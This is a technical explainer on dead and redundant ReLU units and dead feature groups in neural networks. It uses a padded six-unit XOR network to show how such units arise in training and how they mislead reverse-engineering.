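# Dead neurons and dead feature groups in small networks, and how they bias reverse-engineering

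## What it means for a hidden unit to be unused

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units, or neurons. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units to produce the right outputs. It doesn't require every unit to contribute, and trained networks often contain hidden units (those between the input and the output) that contribute nothing. Removing these units and adjusting a few nearby parameters leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Small networks also often leave out whole groups of features. A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, often as a direction in the space of its units' activations.

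Anyone who only wants the network's answers can ignore unused hidden units, but they are a nuisance for people who want to know how the network computes those answers. A part-by-part explanation will describe some parts that contribute nothing, and may count one mechanism two or three times.

### One hidden layer, and what it takes to explain it

The simplest network with this problem has a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output is a weighted sum of what the hidden units produce, plus one last constant:

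f(x) = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₘhₘ + d, where hᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The vector wᵢ holds the unit's incoming weights, cᵢ is its bias, aᵢ is its outgoing weight, and d is the output bias.

Reverse-engineering such a network means stating which of its parts compute what, then testing that claim. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, split the claim into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the place in the network that carries it out. The "where" is typically a circuit, a subgraph of units and connections with at least one path from input to output. One test is to run the circuit alone and measure the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. The circuit is perfect if the two answers match on every test input.

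Another test is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces a unit's activity with zero, its mean, or its value on another input and looks for a change in the output. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works, gives the example of a unit that supposedly detects dogs. If it does, switching it off should make the network worse at recognizing dogs. Observing that the unit responds to dog pictures establishes only a correlation.

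### Four ways to contribute nothing

A hidden unit is unused, on a stated set of inputs, if the network could compute the same function there without it. The removal may require some repair to the outgoing weights of the remaining units and to the biases they feed, but no retraining. There are four kinds:

- A dead unit outputs zero on every input in the set.
- An unread unit varies with the input, but its outgoing weights are zero, or later layers discard its signal.
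- A constant unit has the same nonzero output on every input in the set, so it acts as a bias.
- A redundant unit has an activity that is a linear combination of the activities of other units in its layer.

A unit that the computation does need is live.

Most of this list dates to 1992, when Sussmann worked out exactly when a one-hidden-layer network has a smaller equivalent, for units with the tanh activation, a smooth curve running from −1 to 1. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) restates the result that a smaller equivalent exists if and only if some unit has zero outgoing weight (an unread unit), some unit has zero incoming weight (a constant unit), or two units have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones (a redundant pair).

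Dead units are missing from Sussmann's conditions, and the reason is instructive. His equivalence covers every real input, and a tanh unit with any nonzero incoming weight varies somewhere on the real line. A ReLU unit is flat over half of its input space, so it can be silent on every input that anyone cares about. Even so, a ReLU unit in the first hidden layer with a nonzero incoming weight must fire for some real input, if one goes far enough in the right direction. Such a unit can only be dead relative to a restricted set. (Deeper layers are different: their incoming activities are never negative, so a unit with negative weights and a negative bias stays at zero whatever the network receives.)

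### A six-unit network for XOR

XOR, or exclusive or, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No single unit of the simple threshold kind can compute it, but two ReLU units and an output can. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the solution, after a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues: one unit adds the inputs, a second responds only when both are on, and the output is the first minus twice the second. Now pad that network with four units it could do without:

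- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2), a copy of h1
- h4 = ReLU(−x1 − x2 − 0.5)
- h5 = ReLU(x1)
- h6 = ReLU(1)

output = 0.5h1 + 0.5h3 − 2h2 + 3h4 + 0·h5 + 0.7h6 − 0.7

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | h5 | h6 | Output | h1 − 2h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
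| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The h4 column is all zeros because the sum inside that unit never rises above −0.5. So h4 is dead on these inputs, although it has the largest outgoing weight in the network and a reader going by weights would probably start with it. The activity of h5 tracks the first input perfectly, but h5 is unread because the output multiplies it by zero. The unit h6 is constant, and the output bias cancels its contribution of 0.7. Units h1 and h3 are redundant with each other, so either one can be removed, but not both.

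*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) gives repairs that keep the output exactly the same when such units are removed. Removing a dead unit requires no repair. Removing a constant unit requires adding its activity times its outgoing weight to the bias of whatever it feeds, which here changes the output bias from −0.7 to 0. Removing a redundant unit requires shifting its outgoing weight onto the units that can replace it, which here gives h1 a weight of 1. The remaining network computes h1 − 2h2, which gives the same four outputs, as the last column of the table shows. Both remaining units are live. For example, setting h2 to zero changes the output at (1, 1) from 0 to 2.

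### Dead on which inputs?

On the input (−1, −1), the sum inside h4 is 1.5, so the unit fires and the six-unit network outputs 4.5. The two-unit network outputs 0, although the two networks agree on every input in the table. Only h4 causes the difference, because h3 is a copy of h1 on every input, h5 has zero outgoing weight, and h6 has no incoming weights.

*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) defines the dead set of a ReLU unit as the region of input space where the unit outputs zero. The unit is dead if that region contains the whole input domain. For h4, the dead set is everything with x1 + x2 ≥ −0.5, which includes all four inputs in the table and the whole square between them, but not (−1, −1).

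A set can also be too small. If someone tests the network on only the first three rows, h2 outputs zero every time and counts as dead, but deleting it breaks the network at (1, 1).

Researchers have picked quite different sets of inputs. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a unit inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays that way. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a large and varied collection of text. In some layers of a language model with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the units never activated on that text. The paper acknowledges that these units may be impossible to activate, or may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the collection. A unit that responds only to such rare patterns would be like h2 with the fourth row missing.

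Serra and colleagues use the strictest definition, requiring the property to hold over a whole continuous domain. They call two networks locally equivalent on a domain if their outputs agree at every point in it, and they use an optimization solver to bound the largest sum a unit can receive there. If that maximum is below zero, the unit is dead on the domain. Their experiments used networks that classify MNIST images (handwritten digits), with every pixel free to take any value from 0 to 1. When they trained without a penalty on the size of the weights, the procedure found no unit to remove in any of the 31 networks at each of three widths. But almost every point in that domain is grey noise that looks nothing like a digit. A unit can fire on some of the noise and still be silent on all the digits, so the result doesn't show how many units were dead on the actual images.

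Some units are not dead but are off for nearly every input. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, look for these units by sampling a batch of inputs from the domain of interest, and remove them along with the dead units. They rightly treat this as an approximation that may reduce accuracy, because such a unit may exist to handle the rare inputs on which it fires.

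### Dead feature groups

"Dead feature group" has no settled definition in the literature. The working definition here is a set of input features, or a set of units or latents (explained below) with a common role, none of which affects the output. Dead feature groups take three forms.

A network may never represent certain input features. The hidden activities of the two-unit XOR network depend only on the sum x1 + x2, so they are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and don't show which input was on. In the six-unit version, h5 does carry that information but has no effect on the output, so finding a feature in a network's activities doesn't prove that the network uses it.

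A group of hidden units may have no effect, as h4 and h5 have none on the four inputs. In the extreme case, every unit in a layer is dead on the domain. No information about the input then gets past that layer, so the network returns the same output for every input in the domain, and running any one of them gives that output. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) handles this case separately from the removal of single units.

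The remaining form occurs in sparse autoencoders, which are tools for studying networks. A sparse autoencoder is a one-hidden-layer network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active elements. Its hidden elements are called latents, and researchers hope that each will correspond to one understandable feature. Groups of latents may never fire, where "never" again refers only to the inputs someone tried.

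### Prunable and redundant units

Four kinds of unused unit are convenient for definitions, but experiments on large networks usually use a coarser division. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes units by the operation that removes them. A set of units is prunable if simply deleting them leaves the network computing approximately the same function on the data. The redundant units are those left over after choosing the largest possible set of units whose activities are linearly independent.

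On the four XOR inputs, h5 is prunable because deleting it doesn't change the output. It is not redundant, because every other unit has the same activation at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no combination of them can reproduce its activity. The dead unit h4 is both prunable and redundant, since zero is a linear combination of any units. The copy h3 is redundant, but deleting it without adjusting the remaining weights halves the output at (0, 1). Under the strict definitions, the constant unit h6 is not prunable, because deleting it lowers every output by 0.7, and not redundant, because the other units are all zero at (0, 0), where h6 is 1. A bias can still replace it.

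Casper and colleagues use three constructions to prove that prunability and redundancy can occur together or separately. Each construction starts with a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activities u and output weights θ, so that the output is θ·u, and doubles the width of that layer.

Duplicating a layer with activities u gives [u, u]. If the second copy has zero outgoing weight, its units are both redundant and prunable. If the second half instead holds new activities v that are orthogonal to u and to one another across the data, again with zero outgoing weight, its units are prunable but not redundant.

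The construction for redundancy alone duplicates the layer again, but gives the first copy output weights ½(θ + b) and the second ½(θ − b), where b is some large number. The b terms cancel, so the output is still θ·u. But deleting the k-th unit of the second copy shifts the output by ½(b − θₖ)uₖ, which can be as large as one likes. In the XOR network, this would mean changing the weights on h1 and h3 from 0.5 each to 5.5 and −4.5, which leaves all four answers the same. Removing h3 without repair now changes the output at (0, 1) from 1 to 5.5, so h3 looks indispensable even though it only copies h1.

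Casper and colleagues also warn that units that can be pruned one at a time may not be prunable together. This happens with the original weights. Suppose that only the label matters, and that any output above 0.4 counts as a 1. Deleting h3 changes the four outputs to 0, 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so every label survives. Deleting only h1 also preserves every label, but with both units deleted the network no longer computes XOR.

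A network can have more hidden units than it needs without any of them being frivolous, which is Casper and colleagues' term for the two types together. Their appendix gives an example in which the first component of the data always equals the parity of the other N components (whether the number of ones among them is odd). One hidden unit can produce the label by copying the first component. A network can also compute the parity from the other components with 2^N hidden units, one for each possible pattern. With N = 10, that network has 1,024 units where one would do, and it uses all of them. Whether real networks fill their spare width with frivolous units therefore has to be measured. In most of the cases that Casper and colleagues measured, the number of frivolous units grew faster than the width.

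Räuker and colleagues list frivolous neurons among the hazards of interpreting networks. They write that a frivolous neuron's contribution may be meaningless or hard to detect with methods such as perturbation. Casper also co-wrote this survey, so it is not independent support. He and his earlier co-authors looked for the damage by comparing synthesized images of what excites the units in thin and wide image classifiers. They found no consistent difference in clarity, but they judged clarity by how smooth the images were, which is a rough proxy. The XOR network shows how the hazard can arise. Setting units to zero one at a time correctly shows that h4 and h5 do nothing on the four inputs, but it also suggests that h3 and h6 matter, even though a two-unit network gives the same answers without either.

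## How ReLU units die, at initialization and during training

The six-unit XOR network has a dead unit by design. Ordinary training also produces dead units because of how gradient descent updates a ReLU unit.

### Why a silent unit stops learning

Gradient descent repeatedly moves each parameter a small step against the derivative of the loss, the number that measures the network's error. In a network with one hidden layer, a single training input x gives these derivatives for hidden unit i:

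- incoming weights wᵢ: g · aᵢ · sᵢ · x
- bias cᵢ: g · aᵢ · sᵢ
- outgoing weight aᵢ: g · hᵢ

Here g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, and sᵢ is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when the unit's sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. A negative sum makes both sᵢ and hᵢ zero, so all three derivatives vanish. If the sum is negative on every training input, the data never move the unit, however wrong the network's answers are. (The same argument applies to the ReLU latents of a sparse autoencoder.)

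Further gradient descent on the four inputs would therefore never change the outgoing weight of 3 on h4, the dead unit in the XOR network. A dead unit's weights are left over from initialization or from the moment it died, so they are a poor guide to what the network does. An unread unit has an outgoing weight of zero, which blocks updates to its incoming weights and bias. But the outgoing weight itself has derivative g · hᵢ, so a single step can bring the unit back into use.

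*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) states the usual conclusion that a unit outputting zero on all the training data will stay at zero forever. This is correct for a one-hidden-layer network trained by plain gradient descent on a fixed set of inputs. In other settings, the unit can become active again in a few ways.

One way a dead unit can recover is through a change in its inputs. Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU*, write that a dead unit can recover only if the distribution of its inputs changes. New data can cause such a change. For example, if (−1, −1) were added to the XOR training set, h4 would fire on that input and start learning again. In a deeper layer, the unit's inputs are the activities of the previous layer, which keep changing as long as gradient reaches that layer by another path. If every unit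 in a layer is dead and no connection bypasses the layer, the earlier layers receive no gradient, so gradient updates can no longer change the dead units' inputs.

Momentum is another possibility, in spite of the "only". An optimizer with momentum moves each parameter θ along a running average m of past gradients:

m ← βm + (1 − β) · gradient, then θ ← θ − ηm

where η is the step size, or learning rate, and β is usually about 0.9. When the gradient drops to zero, m shrinks by a factor of β at each step but doesn't vanish at once. The parameters coast on for a total distance of β/(1 − β) times the last step, or nine times the last step at β = 0.9. This doesn't help as much as it might seem to. The coasting continues in the direction of the step that silenced the unit, so any input that fired just before that step moves even further from firing. The unit revives only if the sum on some other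 input happens to rise above zero on the way.

Weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step, also keeps acting on a dead unit. But shrinking the weights and the bias by the same factor can't change the sign of the unit's pre-activation for any given input.

Revival seems to be uncommon in practice. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* tracked the units of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, as it trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, over 99% of the units that died never revived, by the paper's interpretation. With momentum added to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, about 75% were still dead at the end. Most revivals came when the learning rate dropped, and most of the revived units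 soon died again.

These percentages probably overstate how often dead units stay dead. The paper counts the units that were dead at some earlier point and are also dead now, then divides by the smaller of the two sets. If 100 units had been dead at some point and 50 of those are dead now, the ratio is 50/50, or 100%, although the other 50 have revived. A separate experiment is more convincing, because permanently deleting dead units at regular intervals during training made very little difference to the final accuracy.

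### Dead before training starts

Networks usually start with random weights and zero biases, and some units are dead from the first step. For example, suppose a hidden unit in an XOR network has zero bias and two independent weights, w1 and w2, each as likely to be negative as positive. Its sums on the four inputs are 0, w2, w1 and w1 + w2. The unit is dead on all four inputs only if both weights are negative, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

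With three such units, the probability that at least one is dead is 1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64, or about 58%. With ten units it is 94%.

Units that are dead at initialization can prevent a network with no spare units from learning its task. XOR needs at least two live ReLU units, because with only one the output can either rise or fall as w·x increases, and XOR requires both. A network with two hidden units starts with at least one of them dead with probability 7/16, and plain gradient descent on the four inputs can never revive a dead unit. Adding a third unit raises the probability of starting with at least two live ones from 9/16 to 27/32. It therefore makes sense to train with more units than the task needs, but on average a quarter of them will be dead at the start.

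These odds depend heavily on how the inputs are coded. Suppose instead that N training points come independently from a continuous distribution symmetric about zero. Whatever the unit's weights are, each point independently has an even chance of giving a negative sum. The unit is therefore dead with probability 2^(−N), which is about one in a thousand for ten points and negligible for any real dataset.

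More data doesn't help in the same way when no input is negative. A unit whose weights are all negative then has a sum of zero or less on every input, so a unit with n inputs and zero bias is dead with probability at least 2^(−n), no matter how many training points there are. The points no longer act like separate coin flips, since the same negative weights lower every sum. The XOR unit's probability of being dead is exactly this minimum, because its sums on (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the two individual weights, so it is dead only if both are negative. The minimum is high only when n is small, and with ten inputs it is 1 in 1,024.

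If the XOR inputs are recoded as −1 and 1, no ReLU unit with zero bias starts out dead. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues, 2021) points out that on symmetric data, a unit without a bias that doesn't fire for x will fire for −x. The four recoded points form two such opposite pairs. Recoding helps only the first hidden layer, because later layers receive the outputs of ReLU units, which are never negative.

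### Networks that are born dead

In a deep network every layer has some chance of silencing everything that reaches it, and a single such layer is enough to ruin the network. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* calculates how likely this is for a network with k layers of n units each, and random parameters that are as likely to be negative as positive. Call the network alive if at least one input still produces some activity in the last layer. Then

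(1 − 2^(−n))^k ≤ P(alive) ≤ (1 − 2^(−n²−n))^(k−1)

The lower bound follows one input through the network. Any given unit silences it with probability 1/2, so a whole layer silences it with probability 2^(−n), and the network is certainly alive if this one input survives all k layers. The upper bound uses the fact that activities are never negative after the first layer. If none of a later layer's n² weights and n biases is positive, nothing can get through it. (With zero biases the exponent becomes −n².)

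For ten layers of two units with zero biases, the bounds are 6% and 56%. The paper argues that the true value approaches the lower bound as networks become deeper and wider, and in its simulations of random networks up to 256 layers deep, this happens quickly. The general proof relies on an assumption about how fast the variance of the outputs shrinks from layer to layer, which the simulations didn't clearly support. The paper acknowledges this and notes that the conclusion could hold without the assumption.

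Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018), in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, had already observed the problem in training. They trained ten-layer ReLU networks of width 2 to compute the absolute value |x|. Two hidden units can compute this function exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but about 90% of the trained networks gave the same output for every x. Changing the optimizer or the distribution of the initial weights made no difference.

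The constant output was usually the mean of the target function. Once a layer is dead on all inputs, only the layers after it can still learn, and they can learn only a constant. The constant that minimizes squared error is the mean. When Lu and colleagues switched to absolute error, the networks converged to the median instead.

The probability of collapse falls quickly with width. The second column below is the probability that a ten-layer network silences a given input, 1 − (1 − 2^(−n))^10. This is an upper bound on the probability that a network is born dead, since a network born dead silences every input.

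| Width n | Upper limit at ten layers | Collapse reported by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | about 90% |
| 3 | 74% | over 60% |
| 5 | 27% | over 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% |

The 90% comes from training runs, and the other figures come from a design chart that combines the formula with simulated initializations. Chen, Hao and He (2021), in *A weight initialization based on the linear product structure for neural networks*, repeated the width-2 experiment with ten hidden layers and a standard initialization. Out of 1,000 attempts at each of three target functions, 94.4% to 96.8% collapsed. The highest rate is a little above the 94% limit on being born dead, which suggests that some networks started alive and collapsed during training.

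Chen and colleagues propose redrawing the weights of randomly chosen layers several times before training. With eight redraws, 92% of the networks escaped collapse on one of the functions, but only 21% did on another. They warn that too many redraws make nearly all the weights positive and the network linear.

Lu and colleagues found that batch normalization, which recentres and rescales each unit's sums over a batch of examples, let networks escape from collapse, while dropout (randomly switching off units during training) did not. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, give the signal a path around a dead layer, but the units in that layer can still be dead. The easiest protection is to make the layers wider. *Probabilistic bounds* gives the width that guarantees a network of k layers a probability p of being alive as n = −log₂(1 − p^(1/k)). For a 90% chance, a ten-layer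 network needs 7 units per layer and a hundred-layer network needs 10. Complete collapse is therefore a danger mainly for very narrow networks, but networks of any width can lose some of their units.

### How training kills live units

A single training step can be enough to kill a ReLU unit. Partway through training, the two-unit XOR network might have every parameter right except h2's outgoing weight, which is −3 instead of −2. The network is then correct on three inputs, but at (1, 1) it outputs 2 − 3 = −1 instead of 0. If the loss is half the squared error, its derivative with respect to the output is g = −1, and its derivative with respect to h2's bias and each of h2's incoming weights is (−1) × (−3) = 3. One step of size η on this example changes the incoming weights from 1 to 1 − 3η and the bias from −1 to −1 − 3η, so h2's sum before the ReLU at (1, 1) falls from 1 to 1 − 9η.

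With η = 0.1 the sum is 0.1, and the unit survives. With η = 0.2 the sum is −0.8. The sums at the other three inputs are also negative, so h2 is now dead and the network can no longer learn XOR from these four inputs by plain gradient descent. The step was in the right direction, since h2 was too strong, but it was too large. Deleting h2 now would change nothing, even though the network needed it when it died. Someone who finds a dead unit therefore can't infer that the network had more units than the task required.

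Units can also die slowly. Cornacchia and colleagues studied the extreme case of pure label noise, where a coin flip replaces the correct label at every training step, so there is nothing to learn. In their simulations of networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, the hidden units' biases drifted steadily downward until every unit had stopped firing for almost all inputs. When the networks had no biases, the weights shrank to nearly zero instead, because a unit without a bias can't be inactive on both x and −x.

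The finding about biases comes from simulation. Cornacchia and colleagues' proof covers a simpler setting without biases, in which each input has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere and only the hidden layer learns. In that setting, a large learning rate kills every hidden unit, so noise can kill a layer even without negative biases. A small learning rate brings the output close to zero but leaves a sizable fraction of the units active.

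Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the labels in some real tasks may be effectively random for an untrained network. Their example is the parity of a large number of inputs (XOR is the two-input case). On such a task, the units might die before the network learns anything. This is a conjecture, but it is relevant to work on small networks, which often uses parity-like tasks. Milder label noise isn't necessarily harmful. In one experiment with 240 hidden units, randomizing 20% of the labels halved the typical number of units active on an input, from 94 to 47, and reduced the test error from 49% to 21%. These counts cover one input at a time, so they don't show how many units were dead.

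Arnekvist and colleagues found a less obvious cause of dead units, the scale of the network's target values. They call a unit dead if its probability of firing is below a small threshold ε. For normally distributed inputs, a unit with weights w and bias b fires with probability Φ(b/‖w‖), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. At b/‖w‖ = −4, the unit fires on about 3 in 100,000 inputs, and its gradient is so small that the unit is effectively stuck. The values of w and b for which b/‖w‖ is below any such cutoff form a cone in parameter space with its tip at the origin.

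On four regression datasets, shrinking the variance of the targets produced more dead units, but only when the optimizer used momentum. A likely reason is that small targets need small weights, which puts the best solution near the origin, close to the tip of the dead cone. Momentum makes the parameters overshoot and oscillate around that solution, and some of the overshoots land in the cone. In a linear model with a step size of 0.1, the oscillation begins at a β of about 0.7. Rescaling the targets to unit variance reproduces the behaviour of a network with normal-sized targets, but lowering the learning rate to match the smaller targets doesn't, because the oscillation depends only on the learning rate and the momentum.

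### Noise that goes only one way

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* gives the most general account of how units die during training. While a unit is live, the random choice of examples in each batch adds noise to its weight updates. This noise can push the unit across the boundary between live and dead, but it can't push it back, because noise in SGD comes from the gradients and a dead unit's gradients are zero. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a demon at a gate lets molecules through in only one direction.

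The paper's simplest model represents a unit as a single number that starts at w₀ > 0, moves at random, and stops permanently when it reaches zero, where the unit is dead. With learning rate η, the probability that the unit is still alive after time t is erf(w₀/√(2ηt)), where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. This gives 68% of units still alive when ηt equals w₀², and 8% when ηt is a hundred times larger. In this model every unit eventually dies, and it tends to die sooner if it starts closer to zero or if the learning rate is higher.

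Real networks don't lose every unit, partly because gradients shrink for all units as the network fits its training data. In ResNet-18, the number of dead units rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. But an experiment on a small three-layer network, trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, supports the account that units die but don't revive under SGD. The researchers subtracted the true gradient from each noisy one and trained on the noise alone. About as many units died as under normal SGD. When they trained on ordinary random noise, which moves dead units as well as live ones, far fewer dead units accumulated because some of them revived.

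In ResNet-18, higher learning rates and smaller batches, which both make training noisier, increased the number of dead units. Stronger penalties on weight size did too, because they keep a unit's weighted sums near zero, where a small change can turn it off. Wider versions of the network had a larger share of dead units, but also more live ones.

Adam killed many more units than SGD with momentum. The paper's proposed explanation is that Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so if a unit has had tiny gradients for a while, a few noisy ones can make its weights jump by a huge amount. This is plausible, but the paper has no experiment that isolates the effect.

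*Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (Douglas and Yu, 2018) appears to offer a rival account, in which dying units are mainly slow learners. It models a single unit that receives normally distributed inputs and learns to match a target. Near the solution, the average error in almost every direction is multiplied by 1 − ηp at each step, where p is the probability that the unit fires. With a learning rate η of 0.01, a unit that fires on half its inputs halves its error in about 140 steps, while one that fires on 5% of them needs about 1,400.

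Despite its title, this analysis can't explain permanent death. To make the mathematics tractable, Douglas and Yu let the unit learn whenever the target is positive, rather than whenever the unit fires. The two conditions agree near the solution, but under the modified rule a silent unit keeps learning, so it can never get stuck. Their result is better read as describing units on the way to death. A unit that fires less often takes longer to correct, so it spends longer at risk of a stray step that silences it completely.

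They also measured firing rates in four image classifiers on CIFAR-10. By the end of training, units in layers without skip (residual) connections generally fired on less than half of the inputs. In three of the four networks, the rate fell from the early layers to the late ones. In the fourth, VGG-16, it was lowest near the middle, at about 20% in the eighth layer.

### Dead units in the OPT language models

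The largest ReLU networks covered here with published counts of dead units are language models, and their pattern is different. *Neurons in Large Language Models* examined OPT, a 2022 model family with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. It counted a unit as dead if it never fired on a dataset of over 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

Nearly all the dead units were in the first half of each network, and larger models had more dead units. The paper suggests that early layers detect simple patterns, such as particular words, and that large models have enough units for some to respond to only one pattern each. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 units that each fired only for a few specific tokens.

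The layers with the most dead units were also the layers where the live units fired least often, which makes it more likely that some of the units counted as dead do fire, but very rarely. The measurements come from trained models, so they can't show whether a unit was dead at initialization or died later.

The 350-million-parameter model was an exception, with no dead units at all. Unlike the others, it applies layer normalization, which rescales the activations passing between layers, after each block instead of before it. The paper says this is probably why the model has no dead units. That may well be right, but a single exception can't establish it. A proper test would train two models that differ only in where the normalization goes.

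### Leaky and smooth activations

A ReLU unit can get stuck because its slope is exactly zero for negative sums. An obvious remedy is an activation function without a flat part, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. *Selectivity considered harmful* tested this remedy in networks whose accuracy had fallen when their units were made to respond selectively to particular classes of image. The leaky ReLU eliminated dead units for every value of the constant tested but didn't fully restore accuracy, so dead units were at most part of the cause.

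GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU, defined as GELU(z) = z · Φ(z). It dips slightly below zero for negative z and flattens out towards zero as z becomes very negative. If h4 in the six-unit XOR network used GELU, its sums of −0.5, −1.5, −1.5 and −2.5 on the four inputs would give activities of about −0.15, −0.10, −0.10 and −0.02. With its outgoing weight of 3, it would lower the output by 0.46 at (0, 0) and by 0.30 at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The unit would no longer be dead, and it could keep learning because its slope isn't zero at any of these points.

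This protection is limited. At z = −6, GELU's output is about −0.000000006 and its slope is almost as small. A unit whose sums are that low on every input is dead for practical purposes, although it doesn't meet the definition. *Probabilistic bounds* argues that smooth activations in general replace dead inputs, which give no gradient, with weak ones, which give very little. The authors suspect that the two are about the same in practice.

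Counting dead units in such a network requires a cutoff. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* counted a unit as inactive if its activity stayed within 0.01 of zero on all the training data, and found that units also died by this standard with leaky ReLU and with Swish, a smooth function similar to GELU. But a cutoff on activity doesn't account for the outgoing weight, and a unit that never exceeds 0.01 can still shift the output by 0.5 if its outgoing weight is 50.

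## Why surplus units lose their role in training

An XOR network that starts with ten hidden units might still have six or seven firing when training ends, although two are enough. The surplus units may have almost no effect on the output, or they may be copies of the useful ones. Weight decay, small initial weights and noisy gradients can all cause this.

### How weight decay removes a unit

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. In a ReLU network, this penalty can remove whole units as well as shrink individual weights.

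Suppose a unit has incoming weights w (including the bias) and outgoing weight a. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so multiplying w by c and dividing a by c leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the weight decay penalty to (λ/2)(c²‖w‖² + a²/c²). This penalty is smallest when the two terms are equal, at c² = |a|/‖w‖, where it equals λ‖w‖|a|. For example, a unit with ‖w‖ = 4 and a = 1 has a penalty of 8.5λ, but rescaling both to 2 reduces it to 4λ. *Path-SGD* (2015) had already minimized a weight penalty across networks that differ only by such rescaling. *PathProx* (2022) shows that minimizing the loss with the product penalty is equivalent to minimizing it with ordinary weight decay.

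The unit's strength is the product s = ‖w‖|a|. The unit adds s · ReLU(u·x) to the output, or subtracts it if a is negative, where u is w scaled to length 1. The penalty λs is therefore proportional to the unit's contribution. Its slope stays at λ as s approaches zero, whereas a penalty on s² would become negligible and let a weak contribution survive. So a unit survives only if the first bit of strength reduces the error at a rate greater than λ. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls this the "secret sparsity" of weight decay and compares it to the group lasso, a statistical method that sets whole groups of coefficients to zero.

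A network with one input, no biases and two hidden units shows the difference. One unit has a positive incoming weight and fires only at x = 1, where the target is 1. The other has a negative incoming weight and fires only at x = −1, where the target is 0.05. λ is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared error, summed over the two inputs. With balanced weights, each unit's part of the objective is ½(y − s)² + 0.1s, where y is its target and s is its output. The minimum is at s = y − 0.1, or at zero if y − 0.1 is negative.

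The first unit therefore ends with a strength of 0.9 and the second with a strength of zero. Fitting the target of 0.05 exactly would reduce the error by only 0.00125 but add 0.005 to the penalty. A penalty of 0.05s² would have left the units with strengths of 0.91 and 0.045. The second unit fires at x = −1 throughout, so its removal was not caused by a negative sum.

Gradient descent approaches this zero but doesn't quite reach it. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step eventually multiplies the second unit's two weights by about 0.9995, so its strength halves roughly every 700 steps. Anyone inspecting the trained network will find a small nonzero strength and have to choose a cutoff below which the unit counts as dead.

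The derivation describes the best solution, but training may settle on a worse one. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) tested one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with λ = 0.01. Bad local minima nearly disappeared once the width exceeded the number of firing patterns available on the data. Below that width, they could appear in about a tenth of the regions of weight space that the paper examined. For n points in d dimensions, the threshold is 4 · Σ C(n−1, i), with i from 0 to d − 1. This is 40 units for ten points in two dimensions, but over seven trillion for a hundred points in ten dimensions, so the guarantee is of little use outside toy problems.

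### Weight decay keeps copies, and makes new ones

Because the penalty is proportional to strength, two copies of a unit at half strength incur the same total penalty as one at full strength. In the six-unit XOR network, weight decay therefore does not favor h1 alone over h1 and h3 with outgoing weights of 0.5 each. It does act against the version with weights of 5.5 and −4.5, which produces the same outputs but incurs ten times the penalty.

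Weight decay can even produce copies. Suppose two units fire on the same training inputs and both have positive outgoing weights. Together they contribute (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)·x on those inputs, and two parallel units pointing along a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ could contribute the same. The parallel pair's penalty is λ‖a₁w₁ + a₂w₂‖, which is less than the original pair's unless the original units were already parallel. For two units of strength 1 at right angles, the penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ. Weight decay therefore pushes units with the same firing pattern to become parallel, and once they are, replacing them with a single unit would not lower the penalty further.

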